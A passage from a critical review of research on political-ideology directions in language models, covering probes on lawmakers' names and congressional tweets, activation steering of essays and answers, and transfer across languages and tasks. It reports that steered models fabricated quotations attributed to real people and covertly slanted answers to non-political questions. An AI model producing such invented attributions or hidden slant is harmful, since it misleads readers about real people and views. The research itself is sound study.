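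Kim and colleagues applied the same probes, without retraining, to the 400 most popular US news outlets rated by Ad Fontes Media, which have no voting record. Ad Fontes rates outlets by having panels of one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning analyst score individual articles. The researchers prompted each model for a statement from a news source and started its reply with the outlet's name and "reported that". The average prediction of the 32 best attention heads correlated with the outlets' slant at 0.798 in Llama 2, 0.764 in Mistral and 0.720 in Vicuna.

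The direction's transfer to news outlets shows that it covers more than lawmakers, and a memorised table of congressional scores could not produce this result. But the outlets are also well known, and a model can associate Fox News with conservatism from its reputation alone. It is therefore unclear whether the direction tracks political content or the reputation of a name.

Nourji's thesis includes a control experiment in which the model only had to reverse the letters of each lawmaker's name, a task with no political content. The best heads still predicted the scores at 0.771 in Llama 2, 0.682 in Llama 3.1 and 0.692 in Qwen 2.5. Most of the signal therefore appears whenever the name does, even when the model has no reason to speak as the politician. The political prompt strengthens the signal, but accurate probes are not in themselves evidence that a model has taken on a perspective.

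Text without names provides better evidence that the probe does not rely on them. Kim and colleagues had the models write ordinary essays on political issues and computed the probe's prediction at every token. In one essay on immigration by Mistral, the prediction was liberal where the text described the benefits that immigrants bring and conservative where it described the problems they might cause. In an essay on abortion, the prediction was liberal where the text discussed a woman's right to decide and conservative where it presented the claim that abortion ends a human life. These examples are persuasive, but the researchers left a systematic comparison with human judgements to later work.

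The readings also may not be positions on an absolute scale. Over 90 unsteered essays per model, the average was slightly on the conservative side of zero for all three models (0.143 for Mistral, 0.054 for Llama 2 and 0.048 for Vicuna). Yet GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, rated all three as left of centre on average when they wrote opinion pieces without steering. The two sets of essays came from different prompts, so the results do not strictly conflict, but the zero point of a probe fitted to lawmakers' names need not match the political centre of ordinary prose.

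### Pushing the heads

If the direction only reflected names, adding it while a model writes about gun control should do nothing in particular. To steer a model, the researchers replaced the output of each chosen head with

$$a_k' = a_k + \alpha\,\sigma_k\,\hat\theta_k$$

at every token the model generated. The weights $\hat\theta_k$ come from the probe, $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations, and $\alpha$ is the steering coefficient, negative for liberal and positive for conservative. The scaling matters because heads differ in how widely their activations vary: for two probes with weights of equal length, a head that varies ten times as much gets a push ten times as large. As written, the update does not scale the weights to length one, so a coefficient of 20 does not mean 20 standard deviations.

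Because the matrix $Q_k$ maps each head's output into the residual stream, steering several heads in a layer adds the fixed vector

$$\alpha\sum_{k}\sigma_k\,Q_k\,\hat\theta_k$$

to the stream at that layer, where the sum runs over the chosen heads. The method is still ordinary activation steering, but the vector consists only of what the politically informative heads could have written, and it enters at many layers instead of one.

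Kim and colleagues chose the heads with the best probe scores, varying the number of heads from 16 to 96 in steps of 16, and used seven coefficients from −30 to 30. The prompt asked for a statement on one of nine issues and started the reply with "Regarding [issue], I believe that", which pushes the model to give an opinion. They generated one essay for each combination of three models, nine issues, six numbers of heads and seven coefficients, for a total of 1,134 essays.

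GPT-4o then rated the ideology of each essay's writer on a seven-point scale. To check these ratings, the researchers had ten people (three Democrats, four independents and three Republicans) rate 21 of the essays. GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with the average human rating, with an intraclass correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean identical ratings. All 21 essays came from Llama 2, however, so the check did not cover essays from Mistral or Vicuna. The rating prompt in the appendix uses a scale from 1 for strongly conservative to 7 for strongly liberal, the opposite of the scale in the results. The researchers presumably reversed the numbers, since the sample essays move in the direction they report.

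### How far the essays moved

In all three models, the essays became more conservative as the coefficient rose. Steering more heads worked better. With 64, 80 or 96 heads, the correlation between the coefficient and the rated slant was 0.607 in Llama 2, 0.396 in Mistral and 0.381 in Vicuna. Squaring these correlations shows that the coefficient accounts for 37, 16 and 15 per cent of the variation in slant. Some of the remaining variation reflects differences between issues. A model may start further left on climate change than on free speech, for example, and pooling the issues lowers the correlation even if steering works well on each.

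Steering was most reliable on immigration and abortion. Its effects were smallest on free speech and trust in science, though still in the intended direction. Kim and colleagues suggest that people take a wider range of positions on immigration and abortion.

Llama 2's sample essays help show what a correlation of 0.6 means. Without steering, the model's essay on immigration supported a pathway to citizenship while acknowledging concerns about border security. At −20, it called for action against systemic injustice in the immigration system, and at 20, it called for controlled, merit-based immigration. On same-sex marriage, the essay at −20 barely differed from the unsteered one, which already defended the right to marry. At 20, steering added a conservative position without removing the liberal one. The model wrote that people should be able to marry someone of their choice regardless of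 gender, and then that marriage should be between a man and a woman.

The researchers also tested two events that happened after Llama 2's pre-training data ended in September 2022. These were a 2023 strike by the United Auto Workers and the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 US law that supports nuclear energy. They gave the model a neutral list of facts about each event and asked for its opinion. The steering coefficient correlated with the slant of the essays at 0.470 for the strike and 0.479 for the law. When asked about the law, the model stressed the climate crisis and marginalised communities at a coefficient of −20, and energy security and dependence on Russia and China at 20. It supported the law both times but for different reasons, which is hard to explain by memorised opinions about the event. However, with only 21 essays per event, correlations of this size are barely distinguishable from chance.

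Incoherent text limited how strongly the models could be steered. The researchers tried coefficients up to 50 in either direction and asked GPT-4o whether each essay was coherent. Beyond 30, it judged fewer than 40 per cent of each model's essays coherent. At −50, Mistral's essay on abortion began repeating the same few words about not being able to work. Even 30 may be too high for some uses. Zhang applied the same update to Llama 2 and two newer models, and dropped coefficients of 30 from a test on voting because the answers were often incoherent.

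Steering also changed the length of the essays, especially on gun control and climate change, where the models wrote much more when steered left than when steered right. Kim and colleagues suggest this might reflect real differences in how liberals and conservatives argue. It could equally be a side effect of pushing the models away from their normal answers.

### Heads that predict ideology without controlling it

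A head that predicts ideology well can still be useless for steering. In Llama 2, the researchers compared steering at heads in layers 1 to 21 with steering at heads in layers 22 to 32. The correlation between the steering coefficient and slant was 0.540 in the earlier layers and close to zero (−0.022) in the later ones. For example, steering in the conservative direction with a coefficient of 20 produced an essay rejecting same-sex marriage on biblical grounds when applied to the earlier layers, but an essay calling it a fundamental human right when applied to the later ones.

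Yet the later layers contain some of the most predictive heads, including one in layer 26 that ranks seventh among Llama 2's 1,024 heads. This may be because the model's output is largely determined by layer 22, so the remaining computation makes little use of the information about ideology in these heads.

| | Llama 2 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single head, correlation with lawmakers' scores | 0.854 | 0.846 | 0.861 |
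| Best 32 heads averaged, same correlation | 0.870 | 0.864 | 0.885 |
| Heads in layers 22 to 32 among the ten best | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Correlation between steering coefficient and slant | 0.607 | 0.396 | 0.381 |

Of the three models, Vicuna had the most accurate probes but responded least to steering. This may be partly because Kim and colleagues chose which heads to steer by their probe scores, and half of Vicuna's ten highest-scoring heads lie in layers where steering had no effect in Llama 2. Three models are too few to establish this explanation, and the researchers did not run the layer comparison separately on Vicuna.

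The choice of vector may also have limited the effect. In Li and colleagues' test on truthfulness, steering with probe weights worked less well than steering with the difference of means. The lawmaker scores are continuous, but the researchers could have split the lawmakers into a liberal half and a conservative half and used the difference of means, which they didn't try. They describe their work as a first demonstration and leave better ways of finding directions to others.

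### A US axis and no target to match

The experiment used GPT-4o's ratings of how conservative each essay sounded to measure how far steering shifted the essays. It did not compare the essays with what conservatives in general, or any particular group of them, believe. A coefficient of 20 does not correspond to any group in the population, so a researcher who wanted to simulate moderate Republicans would not know which value to choose.

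The axis is also specifically American. Kim and colleagues applied the Llama 2 probes to 411 political parties outside the United States and compared the predictions with left–right scores derived from the parties' manifestos. The correlation was 0.531, compared with 0.870 for US lawmakers. It was high in New Zealand (0.920), Australia (0.916), Canada (0.883) and the United Kingdom (0.845), but weak or negative in some other countries. Each country's figure is based on only a few parties, but the highest correlations all come from English-speaking democracies. Later researchers have tested ideological directions in other languages and on other tasks, with mixed results.

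Neither the main experiment nor the appendices compare steering with a persona prompt. The essay prompts named no perspective, so the baseline model had no instruction to write as a conservative. Such an instruction might have shifted the essays as far or further, without the damage that steering did to the text. The experiment therefore shows that steering can shift a model's expressed ideology, but not that it can do so where prompting fails.

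The lawmaker prompts were a kind of persona prompt. Each asked the model to produce a politician's words, and the probes learned the direction from the resulting activations. Adding the vector while the model writes an ordinary essay may therefore reproduce part of the effect that naming a politician has on the model's activations. If so, the vector would be a poor test of whether a model has knowledge that no prompt can reach, because the researchers used prompts to find it.

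## Does an ideological direction carry over to other languages, tests and tasks?

A direction learned from one dataset may capture little more than the patterns in that dataset. The vectors that Kim and colleagues fitted to the names of US lawmakers could track ideology, party, or simply which politicians appear together in the news. Testing whether a vector transfers to new settings helps distinguish these possibilities. If a vector learned from American English text also changes a model's answers in Turkish, or affects both how the model classifies statements and how it writes essays, the model probably uses something like that direction for politics in general. A failure to transfer is harder to interpret, because the new task may be a poor test of ideology.

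### An English vector in four other languages

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, first measured the political positions of seven open chat models without steering. They used the Political Compass Test, whose 62 statements place a respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. The models came from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Aya Expanse families and had 8 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered in 14 languages, with 11 wordings of the instruction that introduces a statement.

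Within each family, larger models were further towards the libertarian left, and English answers were often among the furthest in that direction. Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian did not follow the pattern. Aya Expanse 8B, for instance, scored on the authoritarian right in Turkish. In the 32-billion-parameter version, 53 of the 91 language pairs differed significantly on the social axis and 44 on the economic one. Because these models' political positions varied by language, there was no guarantee that one steering direction would work in every language.

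The steering experiment was much smaller than the survey, with only Llama 3.1 8B and five languages. Gurgurov and colleagues took 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative English texts from a public dataset and trained a linear probe on every attention head to tell them apart. They kept the 256 most accurate heads, a quarter of the total. The probes were used only to select heads, whereas Kim and colleagues had steered with the probe weights. The steering vector for each head was the difference between its mean activations on the two sets of texts, scaled to length one and added with the same formula as in the lawmaker experiment. The main coefficient of 25 therefore shifts each of the 256 heads by 25 standard deviations of its activations. Steering some of these heads may disturb the model without adding control, because many of them are in layers 26 to 31, and Kim and colleagues found that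 steering the late layers of Llama 2 had no effect.

In English, the answers moved towards the chosen side under all 11 wordings, in both directions. The same vectors, computed from English text, also shifted the answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. Gurgurov and colleagues show these shifts as positions on the compass but do not state their size, so a reader cannot tell whether the answers in Turkish moved as far as those in English.

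The table shows how many of the 62 statements, on average, the model refused to answer or answered with something irrelevant at a coefficient of 25.

| Language | No steering | Steered conservative | Steered liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |

Under liberal steering, the model's position in Turkish is based on about 29 statements. If the model stopped answering some kinds of statement more than others, its position could move even if its remaining answers stayed the same. At a coefficient of 30, steering in either direction removed more than half of the Romanian answers.

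Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that the languages differ because Llama saw different amounts of training data in each. This explanation fits the table poorly, because Slovenian lost almost no answers even though Meta does not list it among the languages that Llama 3.1 supports, while French is on the list and lost many. The amount of data also would not explain why the model broke down in Turkish when steered left and in Romanian when steered right. The Slovenian result is the best evidence for a direction shared across languages, because the model kept answering there.

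### From writing opinions to judging them

In a 2025 conference paper, Zhang applied the lawmaker vectors to tasks other than essay writing in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. GPT-4o-mini generated 240 one-sentence policy statements, one for each of 40 members of Congress on each of six issues, such as abortion and military aid to Ukraine. The steered models classified each statement as leaning liberal or conservative. Zhang steered between 8 and 96 attention heads with seven coefficients from −30 to 30, then correlated the coefficient with the average label.

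Llama 2 judged the statements relative to its new position. With 32 heads steered to the liberal extreme, it labelled most of the statements conservative, and at the conservative extreme it labelled the overwhelming majority of them liberal. Zhang compares this to human confirmation bias.

| Model | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
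| Qwen 2.5 | −0.67 | 0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

According to Zhang, a negative correlation means that a model steered left labels more statements conservative. But the paper codes liberal labels as 2 and conservative labels as −2, which would make that correlation positive, so Zhang presumably reversed one of the scales in the calculation.

Llama 3.1 mostly did the opposite of Llama 2 and called more statements liberal when steered left. Zhang attributes this to the model representing its own position and the position of a text along the same axis. The vector may also have simply raised the probability of the word "liberal", which is one of the two answers.

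These correlations measure how consistently the labels follow the coefficient, not how far they move. Each is computed from seven averages, and a model whose average label barely shifted could still have a correlation of −0.99. With seven points, unrelated numbers would give a correlation stronger than about 0.75 one time in 20, and five of the 15 correlations are weaker than that.

In another task, Llama 2 had to rewrite the 240 statements so that they were politically neutral. GPT-5 rated the rewrites as leaning in whichever direction the model was steered, left or right, even though the instruction to be neutral stayed the same. For a statement about transgender rights in schools, the unsteered rewrite balanced privacy against inclusion, the liberal one added "systemic oppression", and the conservative one became incoherent. Zhang repeatedly found that liberal steering produced fluent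 progressive prose while conservative steering often damaged the text. In bias detection, by contrast, steering left had less effect than steering right.

### Why the simulated votes barely moved

In the voting task, Zhang gave the models a liberal or conservative persona and asked whether they would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump, using 40 versions of the question. With the liberal persona, all three models overwhelmingly chose Biden at every setting. With the conservative persona, Llama 3.1 moved in the expected direction, Qwen hardly moved, and Llama 2 became more likely to choose Biden when steered right.

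Zhang concludes that the models have several partly separate representations of political ideology. Steering strong enough to reverse Llama 2's labels did not move its votes to the same side, as it should have if a single representation governed both tasks. The vote may therefore depend on something that the lawmaker vectors don't change, such as what the model associates with each candidate or with a voter's social identity.

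Other explanations also fit the votes. In a later master's thesis at the University of Chicago, Zhang suggests that the persona prompt may already push the activations so far along the ideological direction that steering adds little. Zhang also proposes that post-training rewards answers that sound cooperative and socially acceptable, and that such answers favour Biden.

The wording of the task suggests a simpler reason. The model's reply began with "The person would most likely vote for", so the task was to predict how a liberal or a conservative would vote. A liberal would most likely vote for Biden, regardless of the answerer's politics. A model that kept its knowledge of American voters should therefore give the same answer at every coefficient. Asking the question without a persona would better test whether the vector affects candidate choice. This reason doesn't explain why Llama 2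 moved in the wrong direction, but one model's odd behaviour is weak evidence for a separate representation of voting.

### From text to images

Zhang's thesis also applied the probes trained on the text of lawmakers' names to pictures. Qwen3-VL, an open model, converts patches of a picture into tokens that pass through the same layers as text. Zhang ran the probes on these image tokens and averaged the predictions over each picture. On 550 official portraits of members of Congress, the averages correlated with the members' voting-based ideology scores at 0.54. On 1,367 images that members had posted on Twitter, averaged by member, the correlation was 0.58.

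Zhang acknowledges that the model may recognise some of the politicians. If so, the portrait results show only that a politician's face and name produce similar activations. Recognition is a less complete explanation for the results with Twitter images, which include crowds, graphics and memes, but the model may have seen some of these posts in training.

The evidence for steering image generation consists of examples. Zhang added the text vectors to Janus-Pro, a model that generates images token by token, and asked for "A politician". Steering left produced softer expressions, and steering right produced stiffer postures. With the prompt "Hillary Clinton" and the coefficient at its liberal extreme of −100, the model showed her in a high-collared Zhongshan suit, the style associated with Mao Zedong. US lawmakers' votes don't reflect that kind of left-wing politics, so steering this strongly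 may take the model well outside the range on which the probes were trained. Without ratings of many images, these examples can't show how reliably the vectors work.

### More than one axis

Zhang inferred separate representations from the votes. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, looked for them by comparing the directions themselves. They split left and right into four axes:

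- economic, from equality to market
- diplomatic, from global to national
- civil, from liberty to authority
- social, from progress to tradition

GPT-4o wrote about 10,000 statements in response to 970 news headlines, with left-wing and right-wing statements for each axis. The researchers then computed a direction for each axis at every layer of eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used the difference of means, a linear probe, and RepE, which finds the line along which the differences in activations between paired left and right statements vary most.

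Hu and colleagues compared directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. In Llama 3 8B, the RepE directions for economic equality, a left-wing concept, and civil authority, a right-wing concept, had a similarity of 0.85 at layer 8 and −0.17 at layer 28. They conclude that a single left–right vector can combine concepts from opposite sides, and that the model separates these concepts in its later layers.

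The high similarity at early layers may not reflect politics. The keywords given to GPT-4o for equality and authority both include "regulation", and early layers may respond to shared vocabulary. RepE also finds a line without determining which end is left, so someone must decide. That would be easy to get wrong at early layers, where left-wing and right-wing statements overlap almost completely. If the ends were swapped for one concept, a similarity between two left-wing concepts would look like one between opposite sides.

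The later layers give better support for separate axes, because the directions there are close to perpendicular. Averaged over the four axes, probes for individual axes classified 92 to 96 per cent of held-out statements correctly at each model's best layers, compared with 64 to 92 per cent for the difference of means and 50 to 84 per cent for RepE. Guessing would give 50 per cent. On statements from an online political quiz and a media-bias exercise, a probe trained on a single left–right axis lost more accuracy than the separate probes did.

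Yet the steering results consist of examples. Hu and colleagues added economic RepE vectors to layers 15 to 25 of Mistral 7B and asked about inheritance as a legitimate form of wealth. At a coefficient of 2, the left-wing vector made the model challenge the idea and the right-wing vector made it endorse the idea enthusiastically. At 2.5, the right-wing answer broke down into fragments such as "agree agree". They did not test whether economic steering left answers on abortion or immigration unchanged, which would be the main practical benefit of separate axes. In Bućan and colleagues' prompt-only audit, personas that specified only economics and government also shifted answers on tradition, so a similar spillover from steering would not be surprising.

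Hu and colleagues also looked at which words each layer favoured for one statement, on taxing the rich. They converted each layer's residual stream into next-token probabilities as if it were the last layer. With right-wing steering, later layers favoured "negative", but the last two replaced it with "subject", the start of an answer that calls the question subjective. In a case like this, steering changes the model's internal state but the change does not reach the text, so a researcher who scored only the text would miss it.

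### Economic and social bias by layer

In *Steering Towards Fairness*, Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025) tried to make DeepSeek 7B and Mistral 7B neutral on each of the two Political Compass axes separately. They used statements adapted from the test in English, Urdu and Punjabi. For each axis, they trained a classifier on the activations at each of layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24, and used each classifier's weights as a steering vector. They tried adding either one vector at its own layer or a weighted average of all five vectors at all five layers.

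In English, the averaged vector cut the social bias score by 50 per cent but the economic score by less than 5 per cent. Single vectors reduced economic bias by up to 30 per cent, with the largest reduction at layer 16, but social bias by less than 5 per cent. A model may store economic and social views differently, but a difference between the two sets of prompts could also explain these results.

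Nadeem and colleagues report the 50 per cent reduction at every layer they tested. But they add the averaged vector at all five layers at once, so the result can't show which layer matters. The peak at layer 16 is more informative, and it matches Hu and colleagues' finding that intervening at middle layers is most effective.

The bias score itself is crude. It counts words from two lists and computes

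$$B = \frac{n_{+} - n_{-}}{n_{+} + n_{-}}$$

where, on the social axis, $n_{+}$ counts words such as "equality" and "rights", and $n_{-}$ counts words such as "traditional" and "heritage". A reply that uses "equality" once and no conservative word gets the maximum score of 1, while a reply that makes the same argument in other words gets 0. Steering could therefore lower the score by changing the model's vocabulary and leaving its position alone.

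Nadeem and colleagues used a separate classifier for Urdu to rate how strongly each reply agreed with the statement. Steering moved Mistral's economic score from 2.5 to 0 and DeepSeek's from −1 to 0. The models started on opposite sides of the centre, so adding a vector with the same sign should not have moved both to 0. Either the researchers chose the sign for each model, which they do not mention, or steering made the answers less committal in general.

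### Forced choices and open answers

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues object more generally to this kind of test. Researchers who use the Political Compass usually force a model to pick one of four options. The answers change with the prompt's wording and with how strictly it requires a choice, and models can express different views when they answer freely. According to Gurgurov and colleagues, open answers were more right-wing and libertarian than forced ones in the two models that Röttger and colleagues compared, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5.

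A vector that changes a model's position on the political compass may have changed only how the model chooses between options. Dierking and colleagues found that after one-sided training, Llama almost never picked the opposing answer from a list but could still argue for it in its own words.

Gurgurov and colleagues partly answer the objection about wording, because their English results moved the same way under all 11 instructions. However, the instructions differed only in phrases such as "State your opinion on the following proposition". The statements and the four answer options never changed, and every prompt required a single choice. Gurgurov and colleagues accept that forced answers may not capture how the model normally behaves.

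The other experiments let models write freely. Nadeem and colleagues scored the free text mainly by counting words, and Hu and colleagues did not score it. Zhang's labels and votes are forced choices too, but the neutral rewrites are free text, which GPT-5 rated for slant. Those rewrites and the essays from the original lawmaker experiment are the best evidence that steering changes what a model writes in free text.

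That evidence is all in English, and the rewrites come only from Llama 2. The test on Urdu replies used a better measure than word counts, but it aimed to make the replies neutral. So it is unclear whether an English vector can make a model argue a conservative case in Turkish, or only make it choose the conservative option from a list.

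## A partisan direction learned from tweets by members of Congress

Kim and colleagues learned their direction from politicians' names, so it may track reputations as much as political content. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, instead used 190,491 tweets that sitting members of the US Congress posted between September 2016 and February 2023, each labelled with its author's party. She ran them through the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Because the labels record party rather than ideology, the resulting direction separates Republicans from Democrats but does not necessarily place moderates between them.

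### A probe at every layer

Tam trained a linear probe at each of the model's 32 layers to predict the party of a tweet's author from the residual stream at the tweet's last token. She evaluated the probes by AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen Republican tweet a more Republican score than a randomly chosen Democratic one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

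In the first five layers, the probe's AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70. It passed 0.92 at layer 14 and changed little after that. Tam takes the low early figures to mean that those layers capture little more than surface vocabulary. But the probe reads only the last token, and in the early layers little information from the rest of the tweet can have reached it. A classifier that saw every word might do much better than 0.70 from vocabulary alone.

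Tam chose layer 18 for steering. The last layer had the highest AUC, but no later layers can process a change made there. At layer 14 the direction had only just become stable, in that probes trained on different parts of the data pointed almost the same way. At layer 18 the direction is stable, and more than a dozen layers remain to process the change. Steering at late layers failed in Llama 2, which supports this choice.

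### Why the difference of means separates the parties poorly

At layer 18 the probe's AUC was 0.945, or 0.935 in cross-validation, which tests each tweet with a probe that was not trained on it. The difference of means at the same layer had an AUC of only 0.715. Tam concludes from this gap that the model represents partisanship in more than one dimension. The gap alone does not show this, because the probe is also a single direction and separates the parties well. The gap could arise because tweets from the same party vary a great deal along the line between the two party averages.

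An invented example with two dimensions shows how. On the first dimension, the party averages are 2 units apart, but tweets from the same party scatter widely, with a standard deviation of 3. On the second, the averages are only 1 unit apart, but the standard deviation is 0.5. If the scatter is normal, and independent between the dimensions, a direction $w$ separates the parties with

$$\text{AUC}(w) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\Delta\mu}{\sqrt{2\,w^\top \Sigma\, w}}\right)$$

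where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference of means, $\Sigma$ describes the scatter within each party, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The difference of means, $(2, 1)$, gives an AUC of 0.72. The best direction relies almost entirely on the second dimension and gives 0.93. A single well-chosen axis can therefore account for both of the figures that Tam found.

Sadeghi and Becker found similar gaps for truthfulness and sentiment, with AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98 for the best probes and 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. But in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the two methods gave nearly identical directions for compassion. Their directions for honesty diverged in a Qwen model, where the two classes overlapped more.

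A difference of means can steer a model more strongly than a probe direction. For truthfulness, Sadeghi and Becker's best probe changed the model's answers only 21 to 64 per cent as much as the difference of means did when both disturbed neutral text equally. For sentiment, the probe did about as well. Tam steered with the probe direction and does not compare it with the difference of means, so the same data might have yielded a stronger steering vector.

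### The probe and the model's stated answer

Tam also gave the model one tweet at a time and asked it directly for the author's party. It answered correctly 64.4 per cent of the time. She infers that the model encodes much more information about party than it uses when asked.

Accuracy and AUC are not directly comparable. Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, while AUC measures how well the scores rank one party's tweets above the other's. Tam points out that many tweets have no partisan content, such as the "Happy Festivus" greeting that the Republican senator Rand Paul posts every December. The model has to guess on such tweets, which lowers its accuracy, but a probe can score them near the middle without lowering its AUC much.

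It is possible to work out how much of the gap this explains. Suppose that the parties are equally represented, that a share $q$ of each party's tweets is uninformative, and that a classifier gets all the others right. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{q}{2}, \qquad \text{AUC} = 1 - \frac{q^2}{2}$$

Uninformative tweets lower AUC more slowly than accuracy because only pairs in which both tweets are uninformative are ranked at random. No other ranking of the tweets gives a higher AUC for the same accuracy, so an AUC of 0.935 implies an accuracy of at least 82 per cent at the best cut-off. Uninformative tweets would have to make up 71 per cent of the total to lower accuracy to 64.4 per cent, and then no probe could have an AUC above 0.75. The choice of measure therefore explains only part of the gap.

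The probe learned from well over 100,000 labelled tweets, while the model had to answer without examples. Some of what the probe learned may be specific to these accounts. For example, a probe that has seen several Festivus greetings labelled "Republican" can classify the next one, even though a reader who doesn't know who posts them couldn't infer the party from the text.

Classifiers trained on the text of tweets can also reach high accuracy, depending on the method and the data. *distilbert-political-tweets*, a small language model fine-tuned on 99,693 tweets that US senators posted in 2021, is about 91 per cent accurate. In Bytepawn's *Predicting party affiliation of US politicians using fasttext*, a simpler classifier scored 92.9 per cent on the tweets it had trained on but only 74.6 per cent on new ones.

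The model's answers may also have favoured one party, which would lower its accuracy even if it could rank the tweets well. A fairer test would rank the tweets by the probability the model gives to the answer "Republican" and compute the AUC. Another would include some labelled tweets in the prompt. Without such a test, the result shows that a trained probe can recover party from the activations, but not that the model had already identified the party and failed to report it.

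### Steering 150 prompts

Tam then steered the model as it completed 150 sentence openings on contested subjects such as health care, taxes and affirmative action. She describes the size of the push as 15 to 30 per cent of the activation's norm, or length.

Steering reversed the stance of some completions. The model continued "Medicare for All would" with praise for a fairer and more effective system when steered left, and with "a nightmare for taxpayers" when steered right. Other completions kept much of their content but adopted one party's vocabulary and style of argument. For example, the model described Senator Bernie Sanders as a champion of the working class when steered left and as a representative of "the radical left" when steered right.

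In a third pattern, which Tam considers the most serious, the model invented statements and attributed them to real people. At the weakest setting, it presented the attack on Medicare for All as a quotation from the Alabama Republican Mo Brooks, with a made-up estimate of a 20 to 30 per cent tax increase. In other completions, it attributed statements to Anthony Fauci and the Democratic senator Debbie Stabenow when steered left, and to the physicians Marc Siegel and Paul Offit when steered right.

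Tam argues that the direction must carry information about who speaks for which party, since the model picked speakers who suit the steered party. Offit is a poor example of this, because he is a vaccine researcher best known for opposing the anti-vaccine movement.

The published examples are also less regular than the paper suggests in calling them "systematic and predictable". When steered right, the model still opposed repealing Obamacare, now citing medical associations. On adding seats to the Supreme Court, an idea supported mostly by Democrats, the model wrote that Barack Obama called it a "grave threat" when steered left, and argued that the Constitution allows it when steered right. A follow-up paper, *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026), acknowledges that steering sometimes had the opposite of the expected effect. Neither paper reports how many of the 150 prompts moved in the intended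 direction, so the size of the shift is unknown.

### Where to move and which car to buy

Tam also steered answers to five questions with no explicit political content, using the weakest setting. When asked for the best places in the United States to move to, the model recommended Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left. When steered right, it listed Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa, and stressed their low costs. When asked about the American Dream, it described a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates when steered left and an episode of *The Federalist Radio Hour*, a conservative podcast, when steered right.

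She reports that steering did not affect answers about which car to buy or the best energy source for a home. She suggests that the direction influences only topics that have acquired partisan associations in the training data. The energy answers were almost the same, but the car answers differed. The leftward one recommended a Honda CR-V, and the rightward one began with electric and hybrid cars.

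The model's answer to a question about the biggest challenge facing young people did change, but not in an obviously partisan way. When steered to the right, the model named affordable housing, education and jobs that pay a living wage. If text generation involved any randomness, some of these differences could also appear between two unsteered runs. Running each question several times would show which differences are due to steering.

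### Why removing the direction did not give neutral text

If one direction held all the partisan content, ablating it should leave neutral text. For the prompt about Sanders it did, giving a plain biographical description. But the model then continued "Medicare for All would" with "a step back for patient care", a conservative argument, and its completion on repealing Obamacare still leaned left. Tam gives three possible explanations, which are compatible with one another:

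- The model may lean left throughout its weights, because of its training text or the preferences of the people who rated its answers, and then no single direction contains the lean.
- Partisanship may occupy several dimensions, of which ablation removes only one.
- Later layers may restore the partisan signal from information that the probe did not capture.

A general left-wing lean can't explain the conservative completion about Medicare. The choice of direction makes the second explanation more specific, because ablating the probe direction does not remove the difference between the party averages. In the two-dimensional example above, it leaves 87 per cent of the distance between them, since most of that distance lies on the dimension that has little weight in the probe. Ablating the difference of means would be a useful comparison, but Tam does not report one.

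Zero on the axis is not a neutral position either. For *The Neutral Mask*, Tam ran 84 unsteered prompts, including one about cooking a steak, through the same chat model. Their average projection on the partisan direction was 0.169, higher than the average of 0.080 for Republican tweets, although the model's answers were balanced. Setting the projection to zero by ablation therefore moves the activation slightly away from its usual position when the model writes neutral text.

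Ablation may have changed these completions very little. *The Amplifying Mirror* prints the ablated and steered completions but not the unsteered ones, so readers can't check. In the follow-up, the unsteered model completed the Medicare prompt with a neutral description of the policy. But the follow-up's unsteered answers read like chat replies, while the first paper's completions read more like news articles, so the contrast could also arise because Tam formatted the prompts differently.

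### Breaking the direction into features

A probe direction may stand for one general concept or for the sum of many narrow ones. To find out which, Tam used a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation from only a few of them:

$$h \approx b + \sum_{i} z_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $z_i$ is how strongly that feature is active, and $b$ is a constant vector. At most 64 of the 32,768 values of $z_i$ could be nonzero for any one activation. An earlier version penalised active features without limiting their number, and on average more than 27,000 were active, which was far too many to interpret.

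A probe trained on the features at layer 18 reached an AUC of 0.911, compared with 0.935 for the full activations, so the dictionary kept most of the information about party. Tam read the 30 tweets that most strongly activated each of the ten features with the largest weights, and recognised political content in five of the features. All 30 top tweets for one feature were Republican attacks on the Biden administration, and all 30 for another were Democratic tweets about voting rights. A different feature responded to heated rhetoric from either party, and its top tweets were split 16 to 14 between the two. The partisan direction therefore seems to consist partly of talking points from one period of American politics, which may limit its use elsewhere.

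In the follow-up, Tam checked whether the five political features were active on the 84 prompts. They were active on some prompts in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, but all five were inactive on every prompt in the chat version. She then steered with single features at layer 18. When she steered along the anti-Biden feature, the base model called diversity programmes in the federal government "a joke", while the chat model still described them neutrally. She concludes that post-training left the partisan directions in place but reduced their influence on the text.

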